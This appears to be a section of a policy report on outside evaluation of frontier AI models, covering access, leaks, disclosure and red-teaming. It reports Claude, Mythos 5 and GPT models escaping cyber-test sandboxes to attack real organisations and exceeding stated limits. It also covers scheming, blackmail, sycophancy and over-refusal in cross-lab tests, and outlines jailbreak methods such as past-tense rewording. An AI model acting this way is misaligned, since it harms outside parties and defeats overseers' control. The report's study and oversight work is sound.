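Every answer about access to the model itself fits within AL1. The earlier questionnaire also offered two deeper options, unrestricted retraining and direct access to the model's internals, but neither OpenAI nor Zhipu (now Z.ai) chose them. Government institutes have sometimes received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic let the British and American institutes examine several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses.

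The survey also covered practical conditions that rarely appear in a system card. OpenAI gave evaluators a higher query limit than ordinary customers had, while Z.ai set no limit. Developers also differ on whether they record what evaluators type. If a developer keeps the 100 chemistry questions, it could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the questions would no longer be a fair test. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they kept no such records by default. OpenAI said it could turn record-keeping off on request, when technically feasible.

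The companies reported all of this themselves, each for only one model. For duration, they gave the longest access that any evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had much less.

### The case against wide access

Anything a developer shares with an evaluator can leak, and the developer can't recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

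Smaller disclosures carry risks too. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Every outside test also takes up staff time, often just before a launch.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and employees of AI developers, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project.

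They call the resulting grid the Access–Risk Matrix. Its rows are kinds of access, from asking the model questions to using the computers it runs on. Its columns are things that could go wrong, such as theft of the model, an accidental leak, stolen passwords, or an account that stays open after the job is over. Most cells are rated low, medium or high. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

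Even letting someone ask the model ordinary questions is rated a medium risk for theft, because they can train a copy on its answers. It is rated a high risk for getting around safeguards. Permission to read the model's internals is rated a high risk for both theft and accidental leaks. Permission to change the internals is considered the most dangerous, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user.

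These ratings, which the authors call indicative, describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an evaluator is to be an attacker or to be careless. Few of their real examples involve evaluators. One concerns a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, and another concerns hackers who stole login tokens from a sales chatbot. The LLaMA leak is the closest to a case involving evaluators. So there is good reason to think that wide access could go badly wrong, but little evidence that evaluators have often been the cause.

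Hurel and colleagues want developers to match their precautions to the access they grant, for example with accounts that expire automatically, checks on evaluators' staff, and secure environments that nobody can copy weights out of. They don't conclude that developers should refuse access, although a developer that wanted to could point to a "high" in nearly every row of the matrix. Charnock and colleagues argue similarly and think developers could already offer AL2, partly because an evaluator can do much of the work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further in one respect, by agreeing to give some embedded evaluators access much like an employee's.

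The matrix was designed to focus on what people do, so it has no column for harm that a model causes by its own actions during a test. Such harm had already occurred when the matrix was published in May 2026, but nobody had noticed it.

### When outside tests reached real companies

Evaluators often measure a model's hacking ability by having it break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. They usually switch off the filters that would block such work for customers, so the test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems from the simulation.

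In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by the security firm Irregular, then broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

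The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, and neither had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. The attacks were mostly unsophisticated and relied on faults such as weak passwords. Anthropic said the filters on its public models would have blocked them, so giving access without those filters made the test dangerous as well as informative.

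Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website in much the same way, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta also disclosed an incident, and ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, reported that Irregular had run the test environments in all three cases. There are so few specialist evaluators that one firm's mistake can affect several leading developers at once.

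UK AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had named some systems as off limits, but it hadn't told the models what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

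Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first suspicious transcripts. It later said the pause on outside work covered models it had not yet released, which may be why AISI could start its own test of Mythos 5 on 25 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also halted some of its riskier training for several weeks.

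Outside cyber evaluations had resumed by 31 August, with conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards. By default the test environment should have no internet access, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision. They should also check that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another way. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none. An automatic monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

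These rules are sensible, and several directly address what went wrong. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the set-up of the environment, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

OpenAI's response was less definite. On 4 August it promised to review how it identifies risky outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop, but it did not announce any new rules. The safeguards already in place came from Irregular, which told OpenAI that it had paused the tests and added protections to the environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also announced a white paper on how to run such tests securely.

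Stricter containment can make test results less accurate. A model without internet access can't download the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger. Anthropic will still consider internet access for particular tests if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits. Building this monitoring will be easier for a government institute or a well-funded firm than for a small nonprofit.

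## Testing a model after its release

Outside evaluators who test a model before launch examine one version of it, with one set of safeguards, for a few days or weeks. Customers may use the model for years afterwards, while the developer changes the product and attackers learn more about it.

### Why a released model needs new tests

Developers can change safeguards without training a new model. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and run code. A malicious website could hide instructions in its text and trick the agent into sending private information to a stranger, so OpenAI launched the agent without ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also limited what the agent could download and made users supervise it on sensitive sites such as their bank's. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI might revisit all three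 restrictions. If OpenAI later turned memory on, an attacker could steal information from earlier conversations that the agent had no access to at launch.

A newer product can also resist some attacks less well than an older one. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT Agent resisted 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data, while the stronger version of Operator, an earlier browsing agent, resisted 75%. ChatGPT Agent was better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages. Because the results differed in both directions, an evaluator who had tested Operator would have had to test ChatGPT Agent from scratch.

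Users discover attacks that nobody tried before launch. One is to rephrase a forbidden request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something, as if for a history essay. Once a trick like this is public, a good test score from before its discovery is poor evidence of the model's safety. OpenAI can quickly update its filters against new attacks on its agent, but each update changes the product again and may block harmless requests.

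New tools can make a model's existing knowledge more dangerous. A chatbot that can order the ingredients for a chemical is more useful to a poisoner than one that can only describe it.

Even if the product doesn't change, evaluators may get better at eliciting a model's abilities, so someone testing it six months after launch may find an ability it had all along. OpenAI describes its ability tests as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more.

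### How to run the tests

An evaluator who wants to find out whether the chatbot's chemistry filter still works first needs a version that won't change during the test. Developers often let programmers request a dated version of a model, which stays the same from day to day. The ordinary app is harder to test because the developer can change its filters or instructions overnight. If she has to use the app, she can repeat some of her first questions at the end and check whether the answers have changed.

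She then records every setting that could affect the result, including the model's standing instructions, its tools, which filters were on, how many times she asked each question and how she marked the answers. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a different score next month comes from a change in the chatbot or in the test.

Next she asks her 100 chemistry questions, along with some harmless ones, while red teamers attack the filter. Even if none of the 100 gets a useful answer, the filter may not be perfect, because one that lets through 3% of such questions would still block all 100 about one time in twenty.

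If a researcher finds a way past the model's safeguards, she reports it to the developer privately, in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. After the developer has fixed the problem, she tests again. She should try new wordings as well as the old ones, because the developer may have blocked only the exact prompts she sent. She should also repeat her harmless test questions, since a stricter filter may block more of them. Then she publishes the version, the dates, the settings and the results before and after the fix, leaving out any method that still works. If the developer doesn't fix the problem, she has to decide how long to wait before publishing, which is harder for researchers who have no agreement with the company.

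CAISI, the American government's testing centre, took most of these steps with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and it later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws but at first thought them useless because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

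CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's team had first concluded that the two bugs were harmless, and would have reported them that way if it had stopped there. OpenAI published an account in September but did not say whether CAISI had attacked the repaired product.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

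OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

The two companies tested each other's models through their developer APIs, and each relaxed some of the filters on its own models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models rather than to ChatGPT or the Claude app, where extra filters and instructions might have prevented some of the failures.

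OpenAI's tests covered four subjects. The first was whether a model follows the instructions of the business that set it up, even when a user tries to override them. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to trick it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 1.000, the maximum.

The second subject was jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The main score averaged the worst tenth of the results. Reasoning models from both companies resisted most attempts, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak.

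The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But when OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, and Opus 4 explained how to screen applicants lawfully, which the grader marked as a failure. Other failures were real. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked "in the past", both Claude models answered, while o3 and o4-mini did not. A different question in the past tense did get o4-mini to explain how to cheat a restaurant inspection.

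Another jailbreak test showed how much the settings affect the results. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and not to give away answers, then tried to persuade it to break that rule. The most successful prompt, which worked on all but one of the models, calmly claimed to come from a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching. OpenAI's models normally accept an extra layer of instructions from the business using them, which Claude models lack. OpenAI left this layer out to make the comparison fairer, but that made the results a less accurate picture of what its own customers could have. With the layer restored, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

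The third subject was hallucination, where a model states something false as fact. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In a factual quiz without web access, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each refused about 33% of the history questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions, and Opus 4 refused 62%. When they answered a music question, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time.

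OpenAI's models nearly always attempted an answer in that quiz, so they gave more correct answers and many more false ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 as for the two Claude models. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, one that answers 30 questions out of 100 gives 15 correct and 15 false answers, while one that answers all 100 gives 50 of each. Which is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. All the models did very well on such questions when they could search the web, so these figures are a poor guide to what most customers would see.

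For the fourth subject, scheming, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks, designed with Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, a model had to tidy up the code for an evaluation, and the scenario made clear that an honest result would end the model's research funding. OpenAI tested whether the model would plant bugs to lower the score. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, but the two companies' models barely differed overall.

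In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), working for Anthropic, used a version of Claude to simulate the user in thousands of long conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes or advice on attacking a sporting event. The models had standing instructions that encouraged this, but with those in place, a direct request was usually enough. Sonnet 4 and o3 were much more cautious, and Opus 4 was in between. A second automated tester, which Anthropic ran 50 times on each model, gave a different ranking, in which o3 was no better than the Claude models.

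The more cautious models sometimes refused harmless requests too, in about 4% of conversations with o3 and less than 1% with Sonnet 4. They refused because they mistook the requests for dangerous ones, whereas Claude models declined questions in OpenAI's quiz because they were unsure of a fact.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, and found some in every model except o3. Some models first advised an apparently delusional user to seek help, then began encouraging the delusion a few messages later. All the models occasionally leaked evidence of apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 resorted to it 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic had changed the scenario for these two, so their figures can't be compared with those of the other models.

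Both companies warned against using the results to rank their models. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which probably made those models look worse than Anthropic's. Anthropic had built much of its testing software for Claude, which had the opposite effect. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the software presented the tools in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic's models were better at secretly sabotaging a task, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to the same kind of problem. They also couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Nobody knows how far these biases cancelled out.

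A competitor has less reason to be lenient than an evaluator who hopes for another contract. But each company knew the other was testing its models at the same time, and they exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. Some results were also out of date by 27 August, because OpenAI had since launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Opus 4.1. Each company said its newer model had improved on some of the faults.

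Neither company appears to have published a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would be easier to scale up. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool for automated testing of this kind. Anyone can now run similar conversations on a public model, but an outside tester working alone can't ask the developer to relax its filters.

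### AISI's repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

AISI repeated its tests in its continuing project on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could. Fortune (2025) reported that the extra safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for experts to review. OpenAI classified GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

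The project began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so some of the work came before release and some after. AISI's staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on almost any forbidden question about biology, so an attacker needs to find only one.

OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and prototypes of the safeguards. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations to see why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards on request and stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a version of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

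AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also trained some of its filters further, and used AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. AISI also found routes by which harmful material could enter or leave the product without passing through any filter, which a test of the filters alone would have missed.

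By the end of this period, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one. AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

This is better evidence of improvement than a single test, because the same team kept attacking after each round of fixes. But it comes from OpenAI's description of the work, which gives no success rates for the attacks at the start or end. An outsider can't tell how much harder the safeguards became to beat, or how many of the reported flaws remained. The conclusion also depends on account bans. Someone who can keep opening new accounts might have more time to develop an attack than AISI assumed.

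### The 122 runs of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests to compare a new simulated network with one it already used. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it set seven models to work on the two networks, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, some models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
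|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With only 122 runs, chance could have pushed this figure up or down. A standard calculation, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. The 19 actions don't belong in this calculation because a model that has gone out of bounds once may do so again in the same run.

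The range would be reliable only if AISI had drawn its runs independently from the larger group that a reader cares about, but the runs were not an independent sample even of other cyber tests. The overall figure depends on which models AISI used most. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and the model had taken unsanctioned actions at the same rate, about 26 runs would have included them instead of 10.

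The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Connected runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs, so the true uncertainty is greater than the calculated range.

Ordinary use differs greatly from AISI's test. Most people don't ask a model to break into a network, and they use it with the developers' filters on. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made the task appear impossible unless the model went beyond its limits. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, so even its ordinary users weren't typical. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, AISI would need a sample of ordinary tasks with the normal safeguards running. AISI has said it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in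 other settings.

A later experiment shows how much such a rate depends on the starting point. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had replayed the most serious run from a particular moment. Mythos 5 began the attack on a real software project in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure is useful for comparing models in that situation, but it would be a very poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people.

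### When the failure is already public

If an evaluator finds a failure in a released model, a customer could have found it first. GPT-4.1 had been on sale since April 2025 when Anthropic discovered how readily the model would help plan an attack. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a day of CAISI's report, but a repair can't undo anything an attacker has already done. If anyone can download a model, the developer can't be sure of repairing every copy, because people can keep using their old ones.

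Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models they tested had been in use for a while, since a major surprise would probably have appeared by then. That reasoning is reasonable for faults that annoy customers but less convincing for misuse, because someone who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to report it to the company.

A late discovery can still improve the tests of the next model. AISI used what it had learned in July to build a simulation of the incident, and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before OpenAI released the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. It warned that the models might have behaved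 differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

The voluntary testing agreements that developers have described don't oblige them to withdraw a model when an evaluator finds a serious failure. The closest promise is the one made in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks the company can't reduce to an acceptable level, but each company decides for itself what is acceptable. Withdrawing a model also costs money and upsets customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many had complained.

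Governments can sometimes force a developer to restrict access to a released model. According to Kumari, the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The government acted on national security grounds, not under a testing agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can now order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an outside evaluator who finds a failure can only report it and hope that the Commission acts.

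## Research without a contract: accounts, legal protection and flaw reports

Many known jailbreaks come from academics and hobbyists who tested a released chatbot with only an ordinary account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some of their discoveries. For example, safeguards often failed in languages with little text online, and customers could train away a model's refusals through the developer's retraining service. The developer neither picks nor pays these researchers, so it has less influence over what they find. But it can close their accounts, and it may be able to sue them.

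### Accounts and the law

A doctoral student who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a dangerous chemical has to ask it for that help, which the terms of service probably forbid. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed jailbreaks. The prohibitions were understandable, because a researcher's messages can look just like those of someone who wants to poison people.

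If a developer closes a researcher's account, she may also lose a tool she uses for the rest of her work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney suspended accounts most often, and it gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work. Researchers who open new accounts can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and some find that the company has also blocked their credit card or email address.

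Some researchers respond by testing milder attacks or sharing results only with friends. Others use models they can run on their own computers, such as Meta's Llama. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up. The authors also thought that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules.

Two American laws add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use their computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

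In 2023 AI researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201. The Librarian of Congress refused in 2024, but the Copyright Office's reasoning helped them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office concluded that three common techniques don't by themselves violate the section: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast users can send messages. Breaking encryption may still be illegal, and the ruling did not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but someone testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as one.

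Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports another reason for the refusal. The head of the Copyright Office thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. She had a point, since an exemption would not have restored anyone's account. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next round of exemptions in June 2026.

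### The request for a safe harbour

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules. More than 350 people signed it.

To protect researchers from lawsuits, the legal part of the proposed promise would commit the developer to treating their work as authorised, making no claim under Section 1201 and waiving any terms of service that forbade that work. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

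The technical part would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, explain and review suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone.

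The protection a safe harbour gives researchers depends heavily on who decides what good faith means. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but kept "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to be fair. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed judging researchers by whether they had followed the rules, which they could prove in court if necessary. A criminal who merely claimed to be a researcher would get no protection.

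Protecting accounts is harder, because the developer's systems have to select which accounts to block before anyone can investigate. The paper suggested letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. It acknowledged that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. As an alternative, it proposed an open appeals process, but a researcher could still lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

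A company can't promise immunity from criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is illegal in some places even as a test, so researchers would need governments to grant them legal protection too.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, but left some doubt about what this covered. The Canadian developer Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), several of the letter's organisers reviewed the position again and said that none of the seven developers they had studied offered comprehensive protection. Their standard was their own proposal,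 which is demanding, but all seven companies could have met it by changing their terms.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Software companies and security researchers have long followed a routine for reporting flaws. The finder tells the company privately, the company gets a limited time to fix the flaw, and then the finder publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version for AI that would also cover problems other than security holes. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that as a security tester he had worked under clear rules about whom to tell and when. With AI models, he instead wrote a paper and posted it online, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

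*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a fuller scheme that 34 authors set out in March 2025. Researchers would file a standard report and follow rules of engagement in exchange for a safe harbour. A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass each report to everyone affected. The centre matters because many flaws are "transferable", meaning that an attack on one model often works on others.

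Some of the same people later built the reporting form. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

Suppose the doctoral student discovers that the chatbot won't write instructions for making the chemical but will correct instructions that contain mistakes. She asks it 50 questions directly and gets two useful answers. When she rewrites the questions as requests for corrections, she gets 31. Her report should include these counts, because one alarming screenshot might be a fluke. She then tries a rival company's chatbot, and the trick works there too.

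She opens the FLARE-AI form, which begins with three yes-or-no questions. She answers that the flaw hasn't harmed anyone yet, as far as she knows, that a malicious person could use it, and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. If it did, the form would direct her to the proper authorities instead of accepting her report, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. She then enters the models and versions, how she accessed them, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and the company policies that the models' answers break. Only six fields are required, but a thorough report can fill up to 30.

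Under the 2025 scheme, she sends this to the coordination centre. The staff notify both developers and a company she had never heard of, which has built a homework app on one of the models. They set a publication date 90 days away. The first developer fixes its filter in two weeks. The second asks for an extra month, and the centre agrees because publishing earlier would expose its customers. The student tests both fixes, then publishes her figures, a general description of the trick and the time each company took.

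Nobody had built that centre by August 2026. FLARE-AI launched in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. FLARE-AI can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Its experts review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. These experts would do much of the proposed centre's work, but a developer could still ignore them. A better reporting form also wouldn't stop the first developer from closing the student's account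 after her third question.

### Complaints about jailbreak reporting in 2026

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Both authors have tried to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers.

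They first complain that most developers have no proper channel for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Google accepts reports of some attacks that use prompts, but it directs reports of harmful content to a thumbs-down button or a legal complaint form, neither of which has room to explain how a jailbreak works. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing these problems takes long-term work by many kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

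Their second complaint is about confidentiality. To report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to join an OpenAI or Anthropic bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. A researcher may not even be free to warn another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

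Finally, developers grade the submissions themselves, often by standards they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model resisted attack has an obvious reason to call a jailbreak minor. Gleave says that developers also dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and don't guarantee that they will act on them. The paper also suggests that some companies may prefer not to have a written report that could later help someone sue them, though it offers no direct evidence that this explains why any particular company stayed silent.

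Both authors would benefit from the changes they want, and the only evidence for the story about xAI is Barton-Cooper's account. The confidentiality terms are stronger evidence because the essay quotes the companies' wording.

Anthropic has since shown that looser terms are possible. After the American government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the company opened a programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from that model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the hacking programme is open and the one for biological weapons is closed. Anthropic could reply that a leaked biological jailbreak might do more damage, but that would only justify keeping the prompts secret.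 It would not justify forbidding a researcher, once the company has fixed a flaw, to say that it existed.

The essay's longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house, much like the centre proposed in 2025, that would also score each jailbreak on a common scale. It would vet researchers and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments about each jailbreak at once. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish. It would also report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the developer took to fix them. A common scale looks achievable because Anthropic has already worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks.

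A body that stored unfixed jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports centrally, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks would have to hold them for a while. The developers would also pay the bounties, and this must not give them influence over the grades.

### Bounties, access programmes and public events

Researchers can also join schemes that require much less of them than an evaluation contract. One is the bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that, without a well-paid legitimate channel, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. However, most bounties cover only conventional security holes, and those for jailbreaks may run for just a month or two and cover one kind of attack. Because bounties reward successful attacks, they can show that a jailbreak exists but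 are a poor measure of how often a safeguard fails.

Through researcher access programmes, developers give applicants they approve free use of a model or deeper access to it. These programmes suit academics who need to run thousands of tests. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that applicants often heard nothing back, and that knowing an employee seemed to help. The open letter therefore asked for independent reviewers to handle applications, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024).

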